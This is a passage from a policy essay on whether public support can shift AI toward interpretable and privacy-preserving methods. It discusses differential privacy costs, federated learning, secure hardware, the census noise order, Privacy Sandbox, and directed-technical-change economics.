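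The call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Rudin points out that the chart contained no data and its axes had no units. She thinks it shows how readily people accept the trade-off without evidence. A funder who assumes this trade-off may unintentionally discourage applicants from looking for models that are both accurate and interpretable.

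In 2021 the programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. Explanations also took effort to read, which could make people perform worse. The findings are useful for designing medical or military systems, but they did not produce a method that everybody wanted to copy.

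Unlike DARPA's speech competitions, the programme had no shared test. Teams tested their systems on different tasks with different people, and an explanation that helps a drone operator may not help an intelligence analyst. As a result, no team could clearly win, and researchers elsewhere had no top score to beat. Many of the tools were also built for image classifiers, and the field was turning to large language models as the programme ended.

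The programme's most lasting contribution may be the people it supported. It partly funded David Bau's work at MIT on what individual units in image networks do. Bau later studied how language models store facts. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project he leads that lets university researchers examine the internal activity of large open models they could not afford to run themselves.

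The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems. It also proposes events at which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security. The plan does not set a budget for the programme or the events.

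If DARPA runs such a programme, it could try to create the shared test that the earlier one lacked. Sparse transformers could help because researchers already understand a few of their circuits in some detail, and Gao and colleagues have published both the models and the circuits. The organisers of a competition could use bridges to connect each sparse model to an ordinary one, ask teams to explain the ordinary model without seeing the sparse one, and score their predictions of what happens when a particular unit changes. Tools that work on small models that write Python might not work on the largest language models, but researchers could at least see which tools produced wrong answers.

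## Privacy-preserving methods: their cost and their spread

A hospital that uses AI has two groups of patients to protect. Those whose records helped train a model may not want anyone to recover their details from it, and those who type questions into it may not want the company running the server to read their questions. Most privacy-preserving methods protect only one of these groups, and protecting the patients who ask questions has taken far fewer resources.

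| Method | What it protects | Main cost | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | People in the data, from anyone who sees the result | Accuracy, data and computing power | Phone keyboards, some statistics, a few small language models |
| Federated learning | Raw data, from the company coordinating the training | Slow communication, which favours small models | Phone keyboards, hospital research |
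| Computing on encrypted data | Data, from the computer that processes it | Very large amounts of computing | Small database lookups, joint statistics |
| Secure hardware | A user's request, from the company running the server | A little speed, and trust in the chip's maker | Cloud AI services from Apple, Google and Meta |

### What differential privacy guarantees

An old survey method shows the idea. A researcher who wants to know what share of people have evaded tax asks each person to toss a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A tax evader then says yes 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time, so a yes from one person proves little. The researcher can still estimate the overall share. If 40% of a large group say yes, about 30% have evaded tax, because 25% plus half of 30% is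 40%.

Four computer scientists turned this kind of protection into a general definition in 2006. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one person. As McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set it out, a randomised procedure *A* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) is in *O*] + δ.

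A smaller privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection. The other term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure, which McKenna and colleagues usually set at one in 100 million.

When ε is 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7. If an attacker would have a 1% chance of reaching some conclusion about you without your record in the data, adding your record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. In the coin survey the factor is 3 (75% divided by 25%), so ε is about 1.1. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee rules out little.

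The definition limits only what a person's own record adds. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part.

### Training a model with noise

To train a neural network privately, developers usually change the ordinary procedure in two places, by clipping and by adding noise:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on that example.
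3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the average.
5. Adjust the weights, then start again with a new batch.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the average, so a small amount of noise can hide whether that example was included. Each training step still reveals a little, so developers use accounting software to add up the privacy loss over the whole run and work out how much noise they need.

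Clipping and added noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual examples, which are often the most informative. Noise goes into every weight, so the total grows with the size of the model. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but require more computation.

### The price for language models

To find out how these losses change with scale, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to predict the best way to allocate a given amount of computing.

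They found that more computing helps only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the benefit almost disappears beyond about 10²⁰ calculations. To improve the model further, a developer needs data from more people or has to accept weaker privacy (a larger ε), so cheaper computing alone won't close the gap.

At 10²² calculations, the best model size is also much smaller with privacy, at about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. For a private model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10. Their planning method needed 5 to 100 times less computing than some common set-ups, so part of the earlier need for computing came from inexperience. But their models filled in missing words and did not write text, and the figures for larger models are extrapolations.

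Google used a version of this method to plan VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model with an ε of at most 2. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest open-weight language model that anyone had trained privately from the start. They compared it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test score | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
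|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha and colleagues put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. The table understates the gap, because VaultGemma needed so much computing for its size. It processed about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at each of 100,000 steps, or about 53 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats. Under a common rule for ordinary training, 20 tokens per parameter, the same computing could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

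The privacy protection did work, though. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training passages to test whether it would reproduce the rest. They found no exact or near copies, while every ordinary Gemma model produced some.

The formal guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The simple rule for combining copies gives a short document that appears seven times an ε of 14, so including all seven copies could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 1.2 million. The model probably leaks far less, but that is no longer guaranteed. Someone whose name is on thousands of web pages has even less protection.

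VaultGemma was still the test case for private pretraining in 2026, when Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues measured how often differentially private models state falsehoods (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*). They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim with an automated tool. VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

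They also tried adding privacy only when training an ordinary model further on new data, which is more common and takes less computation. They trained GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were mostly too recent to be covered in GPT-J's original training, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary further training, 33.8% with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The figure was 32.9% before the further training, so at the strictest setting the model seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics. The losses were smaller on science topics, where its original training had already covered some of the background. Human reviewers also found the private model less accurate, although they often disagreed with the automated tool about individual claims.

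The noise is meant to hide rare details, so a private model should have trouble with a fact that appears only once or twice in its training data. Ramesh and colleagues found that the models often replaced such facts with false ones instead of leaving them out. The noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. In medicine, protecting the patients in the training data could therefore make a system less reliable for the patients it helps to treat.

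Adding privacy late also leaves the original training data unprotected. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. No leading developer is known to pretrain its main chatbot with differential privacy.

### Federated learning on phones

In 2017 Google began testing federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to improve the words it suggests. A server sends the current model to a group of phones that are charging and connected to wifi. Each phone trains the model on what its owner has typed and sends back the changes. The server averages them, counting phones with more text more heavily, and sends out the new model. If a phone with 100 sentences would raise one of the model's weights by 0.2 and a phone with 300 would lower it by 0.2, the server lowers it by 0.1.

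The typed text never leaves the phone, but the changes the phone sends can reveal some of it. Researchers have reconstructed training images and sentences from gradients alone. Google protects the changes partly with cryptography. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its changes and the other subtracts. The individual figures the server receives are meaningless, but the secret numbers cancel out when it adds all the figures together.

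The total can still reveal something about one person, so Google also clips the changes and adds noise. In 2024 it said that all the neural networks predicting the next word in Gboard had differential privacy guarantees, with ε between about 1 and 14. These guarantees cover everything one device contributes, which is much stronger than protecting a single passage.

Protecting privacy was practical here because a keyboard model has only a few million parameters and Google has an enormous number of users. It also let Google train on people's private messages, which are the best guide to what they will type next and which Google would have had great difficulty collecting openly.

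The largest language models are poorly suited to training on users' phones. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than many phones can store. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, a phone would need about 22 hours to send back one full set of changes, and training takes many thousands of rounds. Compression can shorten the uploads a great deal, but training in a data centre is still far faster. Developers also have less reason to train on phones, since they have already copied most of their training text from the web or bought it from publishers.

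Federated learning is more useful to organisations that hold valuable data they can't share. In 2021, 20 hospitals together trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, and it worked better on average than the models they had trained alone. In MELLODDY, a project partly funded by the European Union, ten drug companies improved their predictions slightly by training models together without revealing their confidential data on chemical compounds to each other.

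### Computing on encrypted data

A server can add numbers it can't read. To have it add 5 and 7, for example, you could add 100 to the 5 and 200 to the 7 before sending them. The server adds 105 and 207 to get 312, and you subtract 300 to get 12. Homomorphic encryption protects the numbers far better and allows multiplication as well as addition. In 2009, Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described the first scheme that could handle any calculation.

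The main drawback of computing on encrypted data is speed. An encrypted number takes up much more space than the original, and each operation adds a little random error, which the computer has to clear away before it spoils the answer. Encrypted calculations commonly take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of times as long as ordinary ones. Secure multi-party computation, which splits the private data between several servers, avoids some of this work, but the servers have to communicate constantly. In 2023, researchers using it to run a seven-billion-parameter language model needed about five minutes to produce a single token.

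Public money has supported this field since soon after Gentry's result. DARPA began a research programme on encrypted computing in 2011. In 2021 it started another, DPRIVE, which paid Intel and other companies to build chips that would reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten or less. DPRIVE is a direct attempt to escape the hardware lottery, since DARPA is paying for the chip that a neglected method needs. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated a chip that it said could do some encrypted operations up to about 5,000 times faster than one of its server processors.

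If encryption makes a task 50,000 times slower, a chip that speeds up the encrypted computation 5,000 times still leaves it ten times slower than unencrypted computation on an ordinary processor. Unencrypted AI models run on GPUs, which are much faster than that. Large language models are therefore likely to be among the last uses of encrypted computation to become practical.

Companies already use encryption to keep small lookups private. An iPhone can check an unknown number against a company's list of callers without revealing the number to the company, and Microsoft's browser can check whether a password has appeared in a leak without revealing the password to Microsoft. Each lookup is brief, so users hardly notice the extra computation.

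### Secure hardware

Secure hardware lets a server process readable data while keeping the server's owner from seeing it. The chip encrypts everything it stores in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. Before sending a question, the user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.

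Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Meta followed in April 2025 with a system for summarising WhatsApp messages, and Google in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. None of the three companies had to change how it trained its models. In January 2026 Apple said that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini and would still run on its devices and Private Cloud Compute, so it could replace the model and keep the same protection.

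This flexibility adds little computing time. Researchers who tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 found that turning on its security features slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7% and barely slowed larger models. With a 7% slowdown, a company that needed 100 chips would need about eight more to do the same work.

However, the user has to trust the manufacturer, and people with physical access to the machine may be able to break in. In October 2025, academics showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, a dishonest operator could pretend to be running approved software. The attack did not target Apple's own chips, and cloud companies guard their buildings, but secure hardware does not provide a mathematical limit on what can leak, as differential privacy does.

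### The US census

The US Census Bureau was one of the first large users of differential privacy. It used the method in 2008 for an online map of where people live and work, then for the detailed results of the 2020 census.

The Bureau adopted it because people can combine published tables to learn about individuals. If one table shows that a block has only one Asian woman and another gives the average age of Asian women there, that average is her age. Bureau researchers reconstructed individual records from the 2010 tables, matched them with commercial data, and said that they had correctly identified about 52 million people. Critics replied that guessing would have produced many of the same records.

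For the 2020 census, the Bureau left state populations exact and added noise to the detailed counts that states use to draw voting districts. Early versions alarmed many people who use the data. Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was later dropped (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). The Bureau also loosened the privacy setting in response to complaints. For the redistricting data on people, it chose an ε of 17.14, which allows a factor of about 28 million. Supporters point out that real attacks would be much less successful than this limit permits, but the case shows that a method can be officially adopted while its formal guarantee becomes very weak.

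States drew their districts with the noisy data, and for a few years the method seemed established. According to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026), the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, ordered on 4 June 2026 that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product". The order took effect immediately, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the public had no opportunity to comment. A department spokesperson told reporters that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics.

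According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau can now publish less detail, such as age ranges instead of exact ages, or, as a last resort, withhold figures. Either option could leave little usable data about small places. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves protection closer to the 1980 census standards, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient.

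The change has been disruptive. In September 2026, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, which communities use to plan public services. The Census Bureau published the first results at the end of October, six weeks late, and Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* found that it had set no date for the next ones. The Bureau doesn't expect the survey to comply fully until 2029. The 2020 results remain as published, and Bureau staff can still use noise in research papers. A later administration could also revoke the order before the 2030 census, although the Bureau is already redesigning its plans.

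Like the US Navy with its reactors, the Bureau both sponsored the technology and used it on a large scale, yet one order was enough to end that use. This was partly because the people who used the tables never had to adopt differential privacy themselves. They downloaded figures in much the same form as before, so their skills and software didn't depend on the method. They could see the errors in counts for small towns, but the benefit was protection from an attack that might never happen.

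The order also covers record swapping, in which statisticians exchange details between similar households. The Bureau had relied on swapping for decades, so long use would not have protected the other method either. When a single institution decides which method to use, switching costs can delay a change but can't stop someone with the authority to order it.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for third-party cookies, the small files advertisers use to recognise the same browser on many sites and follow people around the web. The replacements would keep most of this information inside the browser, but Google had to persuade thousands of other companies to switch to them. With one replacement, Topics, the browser worked out a few of a person's broad interests and shared some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random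 one. Another measured whether advertisements led to sales and added noise to its reports.

Few research funders could match Google's position when it developed Privacy Sandbox. It owned the most popular browser, Chrome, and one of the largest advertising businesses, and it worked on the project for about six years. But in October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of the tools, citing "low levels of adoption" and other companies' feedback on their value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

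Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, measured adoption of the tools by checking the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months. Only a handful of companies used most of the tools, and their use was falling well before the announcement. By early 2026, 265 organisations had registered for the tools that required it, but many never used them at scale.

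Google had also kept the old technology available. It originally planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, and researchers found Topics on 30% to 40% of websites when removal still seemed likely, although much of this was testing. In 2024 Google said that cookies would stay on by default, and MarTech's *Google’s Privacy Sandbox* reports that it made the final decision to keep them in April 2025. Advertisers who had prepared for the removal of cookies then had little reason to continue. This fits Arthur's account of expectations, since companies invested in the new standard while they thought it would prevail.

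Competition law made it harder for Google to force the change. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had worried that removing cookies would hurt rival advertising companies, and it obtained commitments from Google about how it would proceed. AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox* reports that the regulator released Google from these commitments on the day the retirements were announced. Regulators may not trust a sponsor to impose a standard even when it is powerful enough to do so.

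Advertisers doubted that the replacements would work as well as cookies, and security researchers showed that someone who collected a person's Topics over time could sometimes identify that person. Companies that adopted the tools would therefore have to pay for a major change whose benefit to the public was uncertain.

The simplest tool, a label that websites can add to a cookie, was the one clear success. The label makes the browser keep a separate copy of the cookie for each site, so nobody can use it to follow a person between sites. Grib and colleagues found labelled cookies on half of the websites they checked, but ordinary third-party cookies were still on 75%. Labelled cookies mostly help features such as login boxes and shopping baskets, and websites can use them without giving up the cookies that track people. Chavez also reports broad adoption of a tool for logging in through another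 company's account, but Grib and colleagues saw no sign of growth in its use.

### Who gets the protection

Ease of adoption explains much of this record, which is close to what the sceptics predicted. Secure hardware reduces the performance of large language models the least and has spread fastest, with three of the biggest technology companies launching services based on it within 18 months. Models trained with differential privacy perform about as well as ordinary models of the same size from several years earlier, and the method is so far mostly a research subject. Encrypted computing reduces performance even more and is limited to small tasks.

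Gboard is an important exception, because federated learning with noise was never the easiest way to build a keyboard. Google accepted the extra difficulty because the method gave it access to text it could not otherwise have used. The same could happen in medicine or banking, where organisations hold many records that data-protection law and their own customers prevent them from sharing. A private model may perform worse than an ordinary one trained on the same records, but if the ordinary one would be illegal, it is more useful to compare the private model with having no model.

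Secure hardware does not protect the people in the training data. A model that has memorised somebody's address can reveal it to a user even when it runs on a secure server. Companies also have less commercial reason to protect these people, who are seldom their customers.

The cheaper protection could also make companies less likely to adopt the more expensive kind. A company can truthfully advertise a private AI service without protecting its training data, and most customers won't know the difference. Explanation tools can similarly weaken demand for readable models.

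Hwang's gap-filler rule therefore implies that public money should go to protecting people in the data. Governments have done a little of this. Britain and the United States offered about $1.6 million in joint prize competitions in 2022 and 2023 for federated learning that also resisted attempts to extract private data. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on judging claims of differential privacy, covering points such as the size of ε and whether the guarantee applies to a person or only to a single record.

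Larger grants for private language models would run into the limit that McKenna and colleagues found, because a funder can buy computing power much more easily than it can gather records from a billion people. The most useful grants may be for smaller models in fields such as medicine, where hospitals together hold enough records but cannot lawfully pool them. Regular public tests of how much training data the leading chatbots repeat would be fairly cheap and would give buyers a reason to ask about the privacy of the people in the data.

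## Whether temporary support is enough, and when it must come

Grants run out and new governments cancel programmes, so a sponsor needs to know whether a safer technique will stay in use after support ends. Climate economists have worked out when temporary support can permanently change the direction of research. Their results concern clean and dirty energy, so they apply to machine learning only by analogy. The analogy can show which conditions matter but can't supply figures for AI.

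### Why research follows the leader

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which expected profit determines which technologies researchers improve. The economy produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, and in each period every scientist chooses which input's machines to work on. A success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so scientists build on earlier progress in the same sector, but not in the other.

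Three things affect the profit from an invention. A given percentage improvement is worth more on a machine that is already good, and a sector that employs more people buys more machines. Both effects favour the more advanced sector when buyers can easily replace one input with the other. The third is price, which favours the less advanced sector because its output is scarcer and therefore more expensive.

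Economists measure how easily buyers switch with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input makes buyers use about 3% more of the clean input relative to the dirty one. When ε is above 1, the advantages of the advanced sector outweigh the effect of price. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, then apart from a small adjustment for progress in the current period,

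profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (clean technology / dirty technology)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

Here α is the share of an input's revenue that pays for machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one-third in their numerical example. If the dirty technology is twice as advanced as the clean one, dirty research is about 2.5 times as profitable when ε is 3, and 64 times as profitable when ε is 10. All scientists therefore choose the dirty sector, which widens the gap and makes dirty research even more attractive in the next period.

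### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A large enough subsidy moves the scientists to the clean sector. Clean technology then improves while dirty technology does not, and once the two are about equal, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy. If clean technology starts at half the level of dirty technology and improves by 2% a year, catching up takes about 35 years. Each year of delay lets dirty technology improve by another 2%, so the subsidy must last a year longer.

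The subsidy redirects research permanently whenever ε is above 1, but it stops the harm only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one-third. If ε is 3, use of the dirty input eventually falls by about 2% a year. If ε is 1.2, its use keeps growing by about 0.4% a year, even though every scientist works on clean technology, because better clean machines make the economy richer and so raise demand for the dirty input too. In that case, only a lasting tax or regulation can prevent the damage.

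When ε is below 1, the two inputs work best together, and scientists turn to whichever is less advanced. A temporary subsidy then has no lasting effect on what they study.

*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports estimates of ε between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy, and above 3 for electricity production, so energy seems to be above the threshold. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI techniques, and the answer would vary by task. A court could replace COMPAS with a short list of rules and lose little accuracy, but a software company that uses a large language model has no alternative that a person can read in full.

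Temporary support is therefore more likely to be enough for predictions from tabular data. Where the safer technique can do only part of the job, use of the opaque one may keep growing, as it does when ε is 1.2. For example, a hospital could adopt interpretable risk scores everywhere and still buy more language models each year.

### Where the analogy is weak

The model has a fixed number of scientists, so anyone who moves to clean research gives up dirty research. In AI, a funder usually pays for a small share of the work while companies keep improving the standard models. If a subsidy moved only half of the scientists, both technologies would improve at the same rate and the gap would never close. A sponsor would have to move more than half of the field to close the gap in the way the model describes.

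Researchers can close a gap more easily if they can use progress made on the leading technology. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a later model in which major inventions can build on either kind of technology, which weakens path dependence but does not eliminate it. If enough knowledge carries over, research ends up divided between the two. Machine-learning methods have a lot in common. For example, a differentially private transformer benefits from most improvements to transformers, so a small group can keep it from falling further behind. But it would also be harder to keep a safer technique in the lead, because researchers could apply its advances to competing techniques just as easily.

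Engineers can also make the dirty technology less harmful, which economists call grey innovation. A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them. Total emissions can therefore go up or down. Inspection tools and secure hardware are the closest equivalents in AI, because they reduce some of the harm from opaque models and make those models easier to sell.

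The American shale gas boom shows how this can affect research. Gas replaced some coal in power stations, which cut emissions at first. But Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that green patents in electricity production have fallen substantially relative to fossil-fuel patents since 2011, two years after the boom began. In a model fitted to the American electricity sector, the lost research eventually makes emissions higher than they would have been without the boom. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the boom caused the decline in green patents. The decline is consistent with the concern that explanation tools will weaken demand for readable models.

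### What carmakers chose to invent

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the theory more directly in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using car industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They counted inventions for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they focused on those for which a company had sought patents in Europe, Japan and the United States.

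Aghion and colleagues needed to separate the effect of fuel prices from everything else changing at the same time. General Motors sells a large share of its cars in the United States and Toyota a large share in Japan, so when one country raises its fuel tax, the increase affects some carmakers more than others. Aghion and colleagues calculated a fuel price for each company based on the countries it was exposed to, then compared how the companies responded.

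Companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Companies with many past clean patents went on to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. A company was also more likely to work on clean technology if its inventors lived in countries where other companies were doing so.

The result on prices is the most convincing, because much of the difference in fuel prices comes from taxes that carmakers do not set. Past patents are harder to interpret. A company may keep patenting combustion engines because its earlier work made the next engine easier, which is path dependence, or because its managers and customers have always preferred them. Even so, the study is better evidence about company research than most of what exists for AI. It suggests that companies redirect their research when the harmful option becomes more expensive to use.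 In AI, fines or lost contracts could have that effect, but a university grant would not.

### Adding a performance cost

In the worked example of Arthur's model, techniques A and B were equally good on average. If A is instead safer but performs 1 unit worse for every adopter, those who lean to A start out valuing A at 9 and B at 8, while those who lean to B start out valuing A at 7 and B at 10.

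A now needs a lead of 30 to win over people who lean toward B, but B needs a lead of only 10 to win over people who lean toward A. From an even start, A is 10 steps from losing and 30 from winning, so its chance of winning is 10/40, or 25%. A sponsored lead of 10 puts A halfway between the two thresholds and restores even odds.

If the cost is 2, people who lean to A get 8 from either technique at the start. Assuming they choose B when indifferent, A loses if the two techniques start level, and needs a lead of 20 to have a 50% chance of winning. The last column of the table shows the total a sponsor would have to pay for that lead, if it pays each early adopter just enough to win over someone who leans to B.

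| Performance cost of A | A's chance from an even start | Lead needed for even odds | Cost of buying that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 20 | 61 |
| 3 | 0% | 30 | 106.5 |

The sponsor's total payments rise faster than the performance penalty, because the sponsor must pay more adopters and pay each of them more. A research grant that cut the penalty from 2 to 1 would save the sponsor 35.5 in payments, so a grant costing less than that would be better value than paying more people to adopt the weaker version.

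### How solar power became cheap

Solar power has had both kinds of help. In 1954, engineers at Bell Labs, an American telephone company's laboratory, demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell, which turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Satellites were a good early market because nobody could refuel them, but in 1976 solar modules still cost about $106 per watt in 2019 prices.

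After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for solar research. The United States also bought small batches of modules to test, then cut its research budget sharply in the early 1980s. Work continued in Australia, where a group led by Martin Green at the University of New South Wales made the first silicon cell with an efficiency of 20% in 1985. PERC, a later design from the same group, became the industry standard about thirty years after they developed it. One of Green's doctoral students, Shi Zhengrong, founded the Chinese manufacturer Suntech in 2001.

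By 2000, solar modules cost roughly $5 per watt, still too expensive for ordinary electricity supply. That year Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. Demand grew quickly, other European countries introduced similar schemes, and Chinese companies built large factories to meet the demand. The price of modules fell below $1 per watt by about 2012 and to $0.38 in 2019. German electricity customers paid for much of this through their bills, at a total cost of well over €100 billion.

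In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated why the cost of solar modules fell between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research together contributed most, though larger factories became almost as important after 2001. They also concluded that policies to expand the market played a key role, partly because companies did more research of their own when they expected sales. It is therefore hard to fully separate the effects of guaranteed purchases from those of research.

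The order of research and purchases also mattered. One gigawatt of solar modules would have cost $106 billion at 1976 prices, compared with about $5 billion at 2000 prices. Research grants made purchases on the German scale affordable, and those purchases then made solar power cheap enough for other buyers. The support was temporary, but it lasted about forty years and several countries shared it. If the United States had been the only sponsor, its cuts in the 1980s might have delayed solar power by many years.

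Buyers would need to treat a privacy-preserving or interpretable model as a close substitute for a conventional one too. Solar power can replace coal power while the sun is shining, but not at night. Acemoglu and colleagues expect renewable energy to be a close substitute for fossil fuels only if people can store and transport it efficiently. A private chatbot that gets more facts wrong has a similar limitation, and a guaranteed market would not remove it.

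### Choosing between policies

Grants and guaranteed purchases are two of the main ways to support a technique. Each option below changes a different part of the worked example.

| Policy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Reduce A's performance cost | Researchers may leave when the money ends |
| Open releases | Increase what each adopter adds for the next | They help whichever technique is ahead |
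| Benchmarks that score the property | Make more people lean to A | Developers may raise the score without improving the property |
| Procurement | Gives A a lead | It is expensive while A performs badly |
| Law | Makes B more expensive or forbids it | It needs inspectors, and a new government can repeal it |

Benchmarks may be the best use of funding if they change what buyers want. In the original example, when 55% of adopters preferred B, reducing that share to 50% helped A far more than a head start of ten adopters did. A test of how much training data a chatbot repeats would only have to change the minds of a few buyers in every hundred.

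Procurement is most promising where the state is already a large customer. Courts, welfare agencies and public hospitals buy many of the systems that make predictions about people from tabular data, and interpretable models often perform well on such data. A government could require suppliers to offer an interpretable model unless they can show that an opaque one is substantially more accurate. This requirement would be much harder to impose on general chatbots, because public bodies are a small part of that market.

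A government can also promise to buy something nobody has made yet. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers supplied suitable ones. Companies were already close to having them, so the promise probably did more for manufacturing than for early research. A similar commitment could reward the first privacy-preserving medical model to reach a stated accuracy. The sponsor would not have to guess which technique would succeed, and would pay nothing if they all failed.

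A law can offset the gap in performance directly. If A performs worse than B by 1, a charge of 1 on everyone who uses B restores even odds. The government could eventually remove the charge, but not as soon as every new adopter starts choosing A. A lead of 20 locks A in while the charge applies, but A needs a lead of 30 once it is removed, so the charge has to stay until ten more people have adopted A.

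### What European law requires

The European Union already imposes duties on both explanation and privacy. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

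The regulation also gives developers some reason to use privacy-preserving training. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion that they would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people were very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. Because the regulation does not cover anonymous data, a developer who can show strong protection could face fewer restrictions on using the model.

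The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This requirement now takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

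None of these rules requires an interpretable model or differential privacy. A company can try to comply by explaining an opaque model afterwards, which is usually easier than replacing it. Because the rules don't specify a technique, engineers are free to find better methods, but no particular technique gets a lead.

The effect also depends on enforcement. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the data protection regulation is 4% of worldwide revenue for a large company. For a company with revenue of €1 billion, that is €40 million. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of paying such a fine in a given year, the expected cost is €400,000, which is too little to justify spending €10 million a year on private training. The chance would have to exceed 25% before the fine alone made the spending worthwhile.

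### Collingridge's dilemma

A sponsor who acts early may back the wrong technique. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can change a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

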